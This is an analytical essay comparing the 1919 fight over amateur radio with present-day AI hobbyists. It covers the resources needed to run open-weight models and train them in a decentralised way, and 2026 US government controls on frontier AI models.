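The League's representatives went to Washington for an explanation. Daniels was in Hawaii, so they questioned Franklin Roosevelt, the Assistant Secretary of the Navy. According to the September 1919 issue of *QST*, Roosevelt said that Daniels had personally disapproved the order, but Roosevelt didn't know why. He said amateurs would be free "as soon as Mr. Daniels would permit it". When a senator asked the same question, Roosevelt gave the official answer about a proclamation of peace. The League told him that the affair had a bad odour and the Navy ought to explain itself, and he promised to radio Daniels.

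The League also heard a rumour that the Navy had found it had no discretion under the wartime orders to hand radio back early. *QST* could not confirm this. The rumour is hard to believe, because the Navy had already allowed receivers again in April, and it allowed amateur transmitters again that autumn without waiting for peace.

Roosevelt's answers left Daniels as the only official to blame. *QST* headed its October editorial "Daniels Only Knows". Maxim, writing as "The Old Man", suggested that somebody send the Navy a postcard to say the war was over. The League's traffic manager, J. O. Smith, complained in the October issue (*QST*, 1919) that one man was imposing his will on ten thousand others, and compared this to the autocracy that amateurs had gone to war to crush. Gernsback had made a similar comparison with Germany the previous winter. The League had always been careful with officials,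 so its use of such language shows how angry its leaders were.

Other parts of the Navy were friendly to amateurs that summer. At the end of June, Lieutenant F. H. Mason offered to broadcast practice messages for them every evening from the Great Lakes station. The League proposed a weather report, a news item and a short message in one of 26 simple ciphers, sent at 25 words a minute and repeated at 15. R. H. G. Mathews, the League's vice-president, thanked Mason and admitted that the average amateur had "always been a little afraid of the Navy".

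A naval station in New York planned to begin similar broadcasts on 5 October. Anyone who wanted the code for them had to send in his age, military service, receiving speed and transmitter power. The broadcasts gave amateurs useful practice, and the Navy could use the applications as a list of possible recruits.

### Daniels's last attempt at a monopoly

The League suspected that Daniels was keeping amateurs off the air until he had a new radio law. On 19 July he had written to Congress for permission to use naval stations for commercial messages, and on 24 July he had written again to request Navy monopolies of ship-to-shore and transoceanic radio.

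According to *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963), Daniels also asked that the President be able to reserve bands of wavelengths by proclamation for ships, aircraft and transoceanic stations. He wanted the Navy to help American companies sell radio equipment and build stations abroad, partly by letting them use government patents.

The letter did not mention amateurs. Navy officials told the League that they had not considered amateurs and were surprised by its alarm. They also denied delaying the reopening in order to push a bill through before their wartime powers expired. The League was surprised to find no sign of a connection. But it reminded the officials that the Navy had tried to eliminate amateurs before, and asked for a law that defined amateurs' status instead of leaving it to officials' discretion. The Navy's communications office invited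 the League to suggest how.

On 28 August the Navy sent a draft bill to the Senate Committee on Naval Affairs. It provided for amateur stations and left licensing with the Department of Commerce. But it would have repealed the 1912 Act, which fixed the amateurs' wavelength and power in law. A committee with one official from each government department would have set those limits instead, meeting in closed session. *QST* called this "small assurance for the continuance of amateur radio", since the committee could not even hold public hearings.

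Two years of closure had evidently made the League trust officials less than it had in January 1917, when it supported the first Alexander bill. Its view of commercial radio had changed less. In September, *QST* called a Navy monopoly on commercial radio "an entirely different matter" from reopening amateur stations.

Even after Congress let the monopoly proposals drop, Daniels still wrote in his last annual report that the government should either control radio exclusively or make it a private monopoly.

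### Greene's two resolutions

William Greene, one of the Republicans who had criticised Daniels at the hearings in December 1918, now chaired the House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries. The League asked him for help, and he began by asking Daniels, through House Resolution 291, to explain, as far as public safety allowed, why the restrictions remained. At the hearings on the resolution, Greene's committee made clear that it wanted amateurs back on the air soon.

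A resolution of this kind could request an answer from Daniels but not compel him to act. When he didn't answer, Greene introduced House Joint Resolution 217, which directed the Secretary of the Navy to remove the restrictions on amateur stations throughout the country. Daniels would have had to obey it if both houses had passed it and the President had signed it.

There is no sign that this happened. The November 1919 issue of *QST* printed the resolution in full and celebrated Greene as "The Champion of the Amateurs", but said only that he had introduced it. The issue reported no vote in either house and said the Navy Department had "cut the ropes". If Congress had passed the resolution, an issue celebrating the result would hardly have left that out.

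The timing also makes a vote unlikely. The October editorial, which described the situation up to the day it went to press, mentioned only Resolution 291, and news of the reopening arrived when that issue was ready to mail. So Greene had probably introduced the joint resolution only days or weeks before the ban ended, which left little time for both houses to pass it. The League's own report at the time did not go as far as the claim that Congress ordered the Navy to reopen amateur radio. Daniels more likely gave way before Congress could vote.

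The news seems to have reached the League in late September, and White dates the end of the ban to 1 October. Continelli's date of November is too late, because the *Service Bulletin Index 1920 1931*, which covers the government's radio bulletin, lists the removal of the restrictions under October. The League hurriedly added a page to its October issue. According to *Liberty*, a later chapter of W2PA's history, it read "BAN OFF! THE JOB IS DONE AND THE A.R.R.L. DID IT."

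That claim is more believable than the League's claim to have defeated the monopoly bill in January. No large company was campaigning for the same outcome this time, and the League had persuaded the chairman of the responsible committee to act for it. Only Daniels seems to have stood in the way. But *QST* did not report his reasons for changing his mind, so Roosevelt's message or the senators' enquiries may have mattered as much as Greene's resolutions.

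The campaign also gained amateurs only about five months. The government was preparing to return the stations it had taken over, and did so by executive order at the end of February 1920. The order also removed the wartime restrictions on all other stations, according to the Monthly Catalog's *Radio stations* entry, which misprints the year as 1919. Without the campaign, amateurs would probably have been transmitting again by March 1920. The extra months did, however, cover the winter, the best season for long-distance work.

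### The terms of the return

Amateurs returned to the air under the 1912 Act, with its old limits on wavelength and power, but the Department of Commerce planned to enforce the rules more strictly. All their licences had expired, and to get a new one, an operator had to receive ten words of Morse a minute instead of five. The Department cancelled the old call letters and issued new ones in order. It was short of clerks, so inspectors could let people start transmitting before their station licences arrived.

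In October the Department also published a rule that transmitters must be inductively coupled, meaning that the spark circuit had to pass its energy to the aerial through a pair of coils instead of a direct wire connection. This excluded the crudest spark sets. The Department expected to grant fewer special licences for longer wavelengths, because ships and aircraft would need more room. *QST* agreed that such licences should mostly go to relay stations west of the Mississippi, where stations were few and far apart.

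In November, *QST* warned its readers, "On your life, don't cause interference with commercial or government stations!" Interference would give the Navy its best argument for closing amateur stations again. The magazine asked every member to act as a deputy inspector, helping beginners tune their sets and reporting anyone who refused to obey the law. *Liberty* describes the League's manager for the Atlantic states hearing mostly silence on the first night back on the air.

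### The Radio Corporation of America

A private monopoly of long-distance radio began the same month. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes how naval officers helped create it. After the armistice, British Marconi again sought exclusive use of General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, offering just over $3 million for 24 complete transmitters. Commander Hooper warned Daniels. Roosevelt, who was running the department while Daniels was in Europe, asked General Electric to consult the Navy before signing anything.

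On 7 and 8 April 1919 Hooper and Bullard, now an admiral, met General Electric's leaders in New York. Bullard told Owen Young, a director, that President Wilson wanted an American radio company. The directors voted to break off talks with the Marconi companies. That left General Electric with no buyer for a machine that had cost more than $1 million to develop, so the officers and Young agreed that the company might set up its own international service.

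By the end of May they had a draft agreement. The Navy would urge Congress to give the new company an American monopoly of low-frequency radio, which used the very long waves that crossed oceans. Roosevelt had encouraged the plan, but when Daniels returned he would not sign it. He said he wanted to consult colleagues in the Cabinet and Congress because the agreement appeared to create a monopoly. He still preferred government ownership, although he doubted he could persuade Congress. General Electric went ahead without him.

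The company bought British Marconi's shares in American Marconi on 5 September, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October, about two weeks after amateurs returned to the air. RCA soon took over American Marconi's patents, high-power stations and staff. Under its rules, foreigners could not serve as directors or officers or vote more than 20 per cent of the stock. Bullard attended its board meetings for the government. Because RCA also controlled the use of the alternator, it had a virtual monopoly on long-distance radio from the United States.

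Daniels had wanted American control and a single operator, and in transoceanic radio he got both, though not under the Navy. The amateurs' campaigns had no effect on this outcome because they had worked by putting pressure on Congress, and General Electric did not need a new law to form RCA. Amateurs also had little reason to object, since RCA's stations used waves of thousands of metres and they had kept the waves of 200 metres, which nobody else much wanted.

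Amateurs had escaped a government monopoly of stations, but they depended on the company for some of their most important parts, and it had great power over the market. Vacuum tubes were becoming essential for good receivers and for the new continuous-wave transmitters. In September 1919 American Marconi advertised in *QST* that, under an agreement between rival patent owners, its tube was the only one that could legally be sold to amateurs. The following month RCA became the exclusive American sales agent for General Electric's radio equipment.

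### What amateurs did with their wavelengths

The short waves turned out to be far more useful than experts had believed in 1912. Amateurs replaced spark transmitters with vacuum tubes and adopted more sensitive receivers. Mathews, the League's vice-president in Chicago, had increased his range from 4 miles to nearly 3,000 over nine years, according to a March 1921 *QST* article that White cites. Later that year amateur signals crossed the Atlantic. Range and reliability kept growing as amateurs explored still shorter waves. They also took portable transmitters to flooded towns in New Mexico.

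RCA briefly tried to organise the amateurs. It took over the National Amateur Wireless Association, whose members set up listening sites for RCA's broadcast of a heavyweight boxing match in July 1921. The association's acting president, J. Andrew White, suggested that RCA could use it to "dominate the amateur field". The company decided that home entertainment was a better business and let the association disappear within a few years.

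Some amateurs wanted to entertain the public too. From May 1921, a local association in Cleveland coordinated weekly broadcasts by its members' stations. On 1 December the Department of Commerce created a separate class of broadcasting station on 360 and 485 metres, and in January 1922 it banned amateurs from broadcasting entertainment. An inspector warned that anyone who played music on 200 metres could lose his licence.

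Congress had not voted on this. The 1912 Act guaranteed amateurs a place on the air, but the Department could still restrict what they did there. Another bill in 1922 would have gone further and let the Secretary of Commerce assign wavelengths. *twenty two in 22*, from the same history as *Liberty*, adds that the bill would have let him charge most amateur stations $2.50 a year. Congress did not replace the 1912 Act until 1927.

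The Cleveland broadcasts stopped in February 1922, after the regional inspector ordered the stations to end them. The president of the local association complained that the policy seemed aimed at amateurs, while Westinghouse's representative in the city welcomed it. The Department had called its ban temporary and said it was considering new rules for amateur broadcasting, but it never issued them.

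## Who are the hobbyists of AI, and what can they run or build?

Wireless amateurs depended on RCA for vacuum tubes after 1919, but they built most of their own stations. People who experiment with AI at home depend on companies for much more. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text by doing arithmetic with billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Its developer sets those numbers by training the model on an enormous amount of text, which takes far more computing power, or compute, than using the trained model to answer a question. A hobbyist can therefore run a model that no hobbyist could have built if its developer releases the weights for anyone to download, but the companies with the best models keep theirs private.

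### Hobbyists, volunteers and companies

The people who most resemble the wireless amateurs run open-weight models on their own computers, for interest, for privacy or to avoid paying a company for each request. Nobody has a reliable count of them. The government could count the wireless amateurs' licensed transmitters, but running a model requires no licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 per cent of the developers who used AI models used open ones. That figure includes people who use them at work and on rented servers, so it is a poor guide to the number of hobbyists.

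Other people modify the models, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of what they want from it. A hobbyist can afford this because it takes little computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of text, so fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, or very roughly a hundred novels, takes about 4.8 × 10^17 operations. A graphics card that performs 50 trillion operations a second would finish in under three hours. Nobody has counted the people who do this either, and many companies fine-tune open models too.

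Volunteer research groups have trained models from scratch, but with help from companies. EleutherAI began in 2020 on the chat service Discord, where volunteers set out to make an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. They trained models with up to 20 billion parameters on computers that companies lent them. In 2023 the group became a nonprofit institute with paid staff.

Marin, a newer project that began at Stanford University, documents its training runs in public as they happen. Its core team is professional. Hall writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the project grew from one full-time employee to ten in its first year at Open Athena, the organisation that now hosts it. The family foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, donated the compute for Marin's largest model, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*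 (2026).

Decentralised training means training one model on computers in many places, connected by the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates community projects of this kind from the work of large cloud companies, which can spread a training run across several of their own data centres. But companies also run most of the community networks. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, describes the best-known three (Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research) as companies in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

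The people who supply the computers are a more mixed group. Some are volunteers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier run that a volunteer community finished in 22 days on consumer hardware. A standard machine with eight data-centre chips would have needed more than three months. In 2026 Pluralis trained the model Pluralis-8B in a run that anyone could join. It took 40 days and used 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards.

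These contributors come closest to the amateurs who relayed messages for the League, but they do not own the model they help to make. Pluralis divides it among their machines, so no contributor ever holds the complete weights (*Agora*, 2026), and anyone who leaves the network has no copy to use.

Covenant AI's network was open to anyone too, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The network also rewarded participants for their compute through a blockchain called Bittensor, according to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). People who supply equipment like that for a reward are closer to small businesses than to hobbyists.

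### What fits on a home computer

To run quickly, a model has to fit in a computer's fast memory. The memory it needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes stored per parameter. At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes. Hobbyists often reduce this by storing each parameter less precisely, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At half a byte (four bits) per parameter, the same model needs 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming computer.

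The best open-weight model is far too large for that. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for the model of that name, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters:

- At 16 bits: 2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes.
- At four bits: 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

A high-end consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so even the smaller version would fill 44 cards, not counting working memory. The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may use a different part of the model.

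Hobbyists therefore use smaller and weaker models than the headlines about open-weight AI suggest. Mozilla used an index combining several tests to compare the best models that fit on each kind of machine. The best model for a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the most capable models of any kind within a year or less. For somebody with one good card, a lag of up to a year is probably a better estimate than the few months that separate the largest open models from the closed ones.

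### The gap between open and closed models

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one on a broad measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

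Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026 on its combined index. On cybersecurity tasks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months in October. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had measured four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

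Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are much less likely to have trained on. The public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of Raschka's index, the real gap would be nearly six months, not three. The post also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted copy performs worse than it should. None of these comparisons includes models that the closed companies have built but not released.

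Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Mozilla examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, and found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. Without the Chinese releases, the best open model would therefore have been almost three months further behind.

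These companies have business reasons to give models away. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computers, and it stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, notes that releasing the weights would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines, which could spread it much further than Moonshot could alone. Hobbyists benefit from this strategy but cannot influence whether it continues.

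Hobbyists also get less than the word "open" implies. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. They can run and alter such a model but could not repeat its training, even with enough compute.

### Why slow connections limit training

Developers normally train a model on thousands of chips in one data centre. The chips process a batch of text, make a small improvement to the weights and share it with one another before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips may do this several times a second, which requires extremely fast connections.

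Epoch AI calculated how long the same procedure would take to train DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. For each update, a computer would have to send and receive a 32-bit correction for every parameter. That is about 43 trillion bits, which would take around eight days to transfer. Training the model took some 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

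Decentralised networks avoid this by communicating less. In a method called DiLoCo, participants each train a separate copy of the model for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments, before combining their changes. They can also send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits each, and add whatever they leave out to the next update.

Covenant AI combined these techniques. Its participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each update by a factor of more than 146. At four bytes per parameter, an uncompressed update to its 72-billion-parameter model would be 288 gigabytes and take almost eleven hours to upload at 60 megabits a second. The compressed update was about 2 gigabytes and would take less than five minutes.

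However, copies that train separately learn less efficiently than one model would. Epoch AI cites experiments in which using DiLoCo on eight nodes (participating machines or groups of machines) instead of one had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. It extrapolates that a network of 10,000 nodes might need six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result.

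Each DiLoCo participant also needs enough memory for the whole model and the extra numbers that training produces, which rules out home computers for large models. Pluralis solved this by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. The machines must then pass intermediate results to one another throughout training, though Pluralis can compress these up to a hundredfold. The method becomes more practical as models grow, because computation increases faster than the amount of data the machines exchange.

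Slow connections matter less for reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful kinds more likely. Much of the work is generating attempts, which separate machines can do on their own. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in this way to make INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion parameters, but it trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on centralised hardware.

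### How much compute can a network gather?

Epoch AI expects that developers can overcome slow connections even for very large training runs, but that finding enough compute will be harder. A rough guide to the difficulty is the rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect finished in November 2024, had 10 billion parameters and trained on about 1 trillion tokens:

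6 × (10 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^22 operations

Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI described in March 2026, had 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, and it still seems to be the largest decentralised run. Pluralis-8B came later but used much less compute.

For comparison, the largest training run with a known estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Companies have probably used more compute since, but they rarely publish the numbers. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for a newer model, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If that guess is right, training the newer model took about 2,700 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B.

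| Model | Who supplied the compute | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer cards, and a few of the operator's | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times as much |
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants with up to 112 data-centre chips | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times as much |
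| Covenant-72B | Anyone with at least eight B200 chips | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times as much |
| Marin 535B-A23B | A charitable foundation | 23 billion in use per token | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 200 times as much |

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin's model finished its main training on 5 November 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, but the calculation of its training computation counts only the 23 billion it uses for each token. The result is close to the 2.7 × 10^24 operations that Marin had planned for a slightly longer run, a figure given in Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). Huxiu also reports that the project used eleven Nvidia systems with 72 chips each. Ten employees with 792 donated chips thus did about five times as much computation as the largest decentralised network.

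Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while compute for frontier runs had grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. However, compute rose only eightfold in the roughly sixteen months between two decentralised runs, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. That is a little under fivefold a year, which would not close the gap. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the earlier growth started from tiny experiments and was always likely to slow.

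Folding@home, a project in which people lend their computers to simulate proteins, is the best guide to what unpaid volunteers could manage. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days. That is similar to the number used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but only about a twenty-fifth of the number used to train Grok 4. The estimate does not account for the efficiency lost over slow connections.

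Payment might attract more computing power. Epoch AI values the equipment behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a frontier training run. But Bitcoin miners work for profit, so a network like theirs would be an industry rather than a hobby. Large companies own most existing AI chips. Five American cloud companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic alone paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

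Better methods can make up for some of the missing compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. The training run used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3's, and less than Covenant-72B's. A volunteer network with equally good methods could build a much better model than any such network has so far. But Magic compared how well the models predicted text, before the further training that makes them useful assistants. Frontier companies can also apply better methods to far more compute, so volunteers could build stronger models without necessarily catching up.

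### If companies and governments stopped releasing weights

If developers stopped releasing new models, hobbyists could keep using the ones they had already downloaded, because these are files that work without the developer's servers. Home users would have the smaller models, and organisations that could afford a large server would have Kimi K3.1 Pro or something similar.

They could also keep improving these models. Fine-tuning would still be cheap, and INTELLECT-2 showed that a scattered network can do reinforcement learning on an existing model. The gains could be large, since Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning and changing some of its design. But Moonshot had a company's compute, so volunteers would progress more slowly.

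The supply of new models would be much harder to replace. If the frontier kept advancing and nobody released or built anything better, an open model that was three months behind in December 2026 would be fifteen months behind a year later. Covenant-72B, the best model that a decentralised network had trained from scratch by December 2026, scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in July 2023, scored 65.6 per cent. Covenant-72B was therefore roughly level with a model more than three years old, whereas downloaded models kept hobbyists within months of the frontier, or within about a year if they ran them on a home computer.

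An open laboratory such as Marin could do better than that, but only if a donor kept supplying chips and the government let it use them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that large data centres are easy to detect and that few organisations own them, so the state could easily find a project that relied on one. Volunteers using their own machines would not need a donor, but they could not build a frontier model in any useful time. Even at its peak speed, Folding@home would have taken about six and a half years to perform as many operations as xAI used for Grok 4.

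## How have governments moved to control frontier AI, and what have open-model advocates achieved?

Hobbyists depend on developers for their best models, so a government could cut off their supply by controlling only the companies that train the models. In 2026 the United States began to exercise such control over closed models. It left open-weight models alone, after two years in which companies, investors and academics had lobbied against restricting them.

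### Four kinds of control

A government could take ownership of a frontier developer or its models, as the Navy came to own most coastal radio stations. It could instead require licenses, which would leave developers private but make them get permission to train or release a model. Export controls require permission to transfer a technology to foreigners, and American law can apply them to foreigners living in the United States. Purchasing rules set conditions for what the government buys, so a developer can avoid them by giving up government customers.

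| Control | What the United States had done by December 2026 | Did it reach hobbyists? |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Had not taken over a frontier developer | No |
| Licensing | Had no licensing law, but OpenAI delayed a model's full release at the government's request | Only as customers |
| Export control | Forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026; wrote a rule on closed weights in January 2025 but did not enforce it | Only as customers |
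| Purchasing rules | Set political and documentation requirements for models that agencies buy | No |

The purchasing rules date from July 2025, when President Trump published his AI Action Plan and signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (Arnold & Porter, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan required frontier models that the government buys to reflect "objective truth", according to the law firm Skadden (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add the new terms to their contracts. Vendors had to supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model (GovWin, *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*). These rules do not affect people who run models at home and sell nothing to the government.

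### Early access for the government

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (the White House, 2026), that told several agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing.

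Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a government standards agency access to major new models before release, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competing with China, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, summarises news reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, lobbied Trump directly before he withdrew it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted only 14 days. The White House did not confirm these reports. If they are right, a few people changed the order because they had direct access to the President, which hobbyists lack.

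On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to companies but refused to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered only closed models and explicitly placed no restrictions on open models after their release. During the review, a company would keep the model in a secure environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended the meetings. Fortune (2026) quotes a source who said that only a handful of companies attended, and reports that smaller and open-source laboratories feared the framework would entrench closed models. An exemption does not remove that fear, because the companies at the meetings could help select early customers and learn the government's standards, which everyone else had to guess.

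### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived on 12 June, and the company complied by turning both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It could not block only foreigners at such short notice.

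Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier releases. It still repeated its view that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

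On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026), and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5. Bove calls the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

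Parts of the legal basis were weak. Commerce relied on its power to impose interim controls on important new technologies, and on a regulation meant to keep items from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners worldwide.

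Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown argues that Congress would hardly need the bill if Commerce already had that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

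The order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. Hobbyists who used Fable 5 as customers lost it for about two and a half weeks, but those who ran downloaded models could keep using them. The dispute was between the government, Anthropic and a business customer, and hobbyists had no part in it.

Commerce could not have recalled a published model in this way. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can only work at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint is the developer, before it publishes the weights.

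### Licensing without a licensing law

On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this. Its head, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

Analysts with different politics concluded that AI developers now needed government approval in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary order had become an involuntary approval system. Lee (2026), a technology journalist, titled an article *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, made the fullest case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created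 a De Facto Licensing System*. He set out the sequence of events and argued that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so companies could no longer treat the government's requests as optional.

In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, that nobody outside the process knew which models the framework covered or who could see it. It was also unclear whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

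Calling this "de facto licensing" is reasonable for the largest American developers of closed models, but the evidence is still thin. It is mainly that Anthropic obeyed an export order and OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks later. A normal licensing law would set standards and let a rejected applicant appeal. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. OpenAI could therefore probably have refused the request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products overnight.

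The government's motives are also uncertain. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the dispute was still in the courts that summer, so the June order could have been partly a punishment. But OpenAI had recently signed a contract with the same department, so the restrictions on its GPT-5.6 suggest that officials also had a more general policy.

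### SB 1047 and the exemption for small developers

The campaigns over open weights began with proposals to regulate developers before they published a model. In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Its final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut the model down.

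No hobbyist could have trained such a model. Even Covenant-72B, the largest model that a decentralised network has trained, used only about one two-hundredth of that computation. Meta's largest open-weight model in the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, was also below the limit, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But its successors might have exceeded the limit, and Meta could not shut down copies on other people's computers or stop strangers from removing the models' safeguards. If the law held Meta responsible for those copies, the company might stop releasing weights.

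Most of the bill's opponents were companies and investors, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised an opposing letter from more than 100 of them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose company had received investment from Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the bill would harm academics and open-source developers. Several Democratic members of Congress from California asked for a veto. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a statement in its favour. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

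Wiener presented two changes as answers to open-source developers. The first would limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Under the second, anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would not count as its developer, so the original developer would stay responsible. A hobbyist fine-tuning a model on a home graphics card spends a tiny fraction of that amount.

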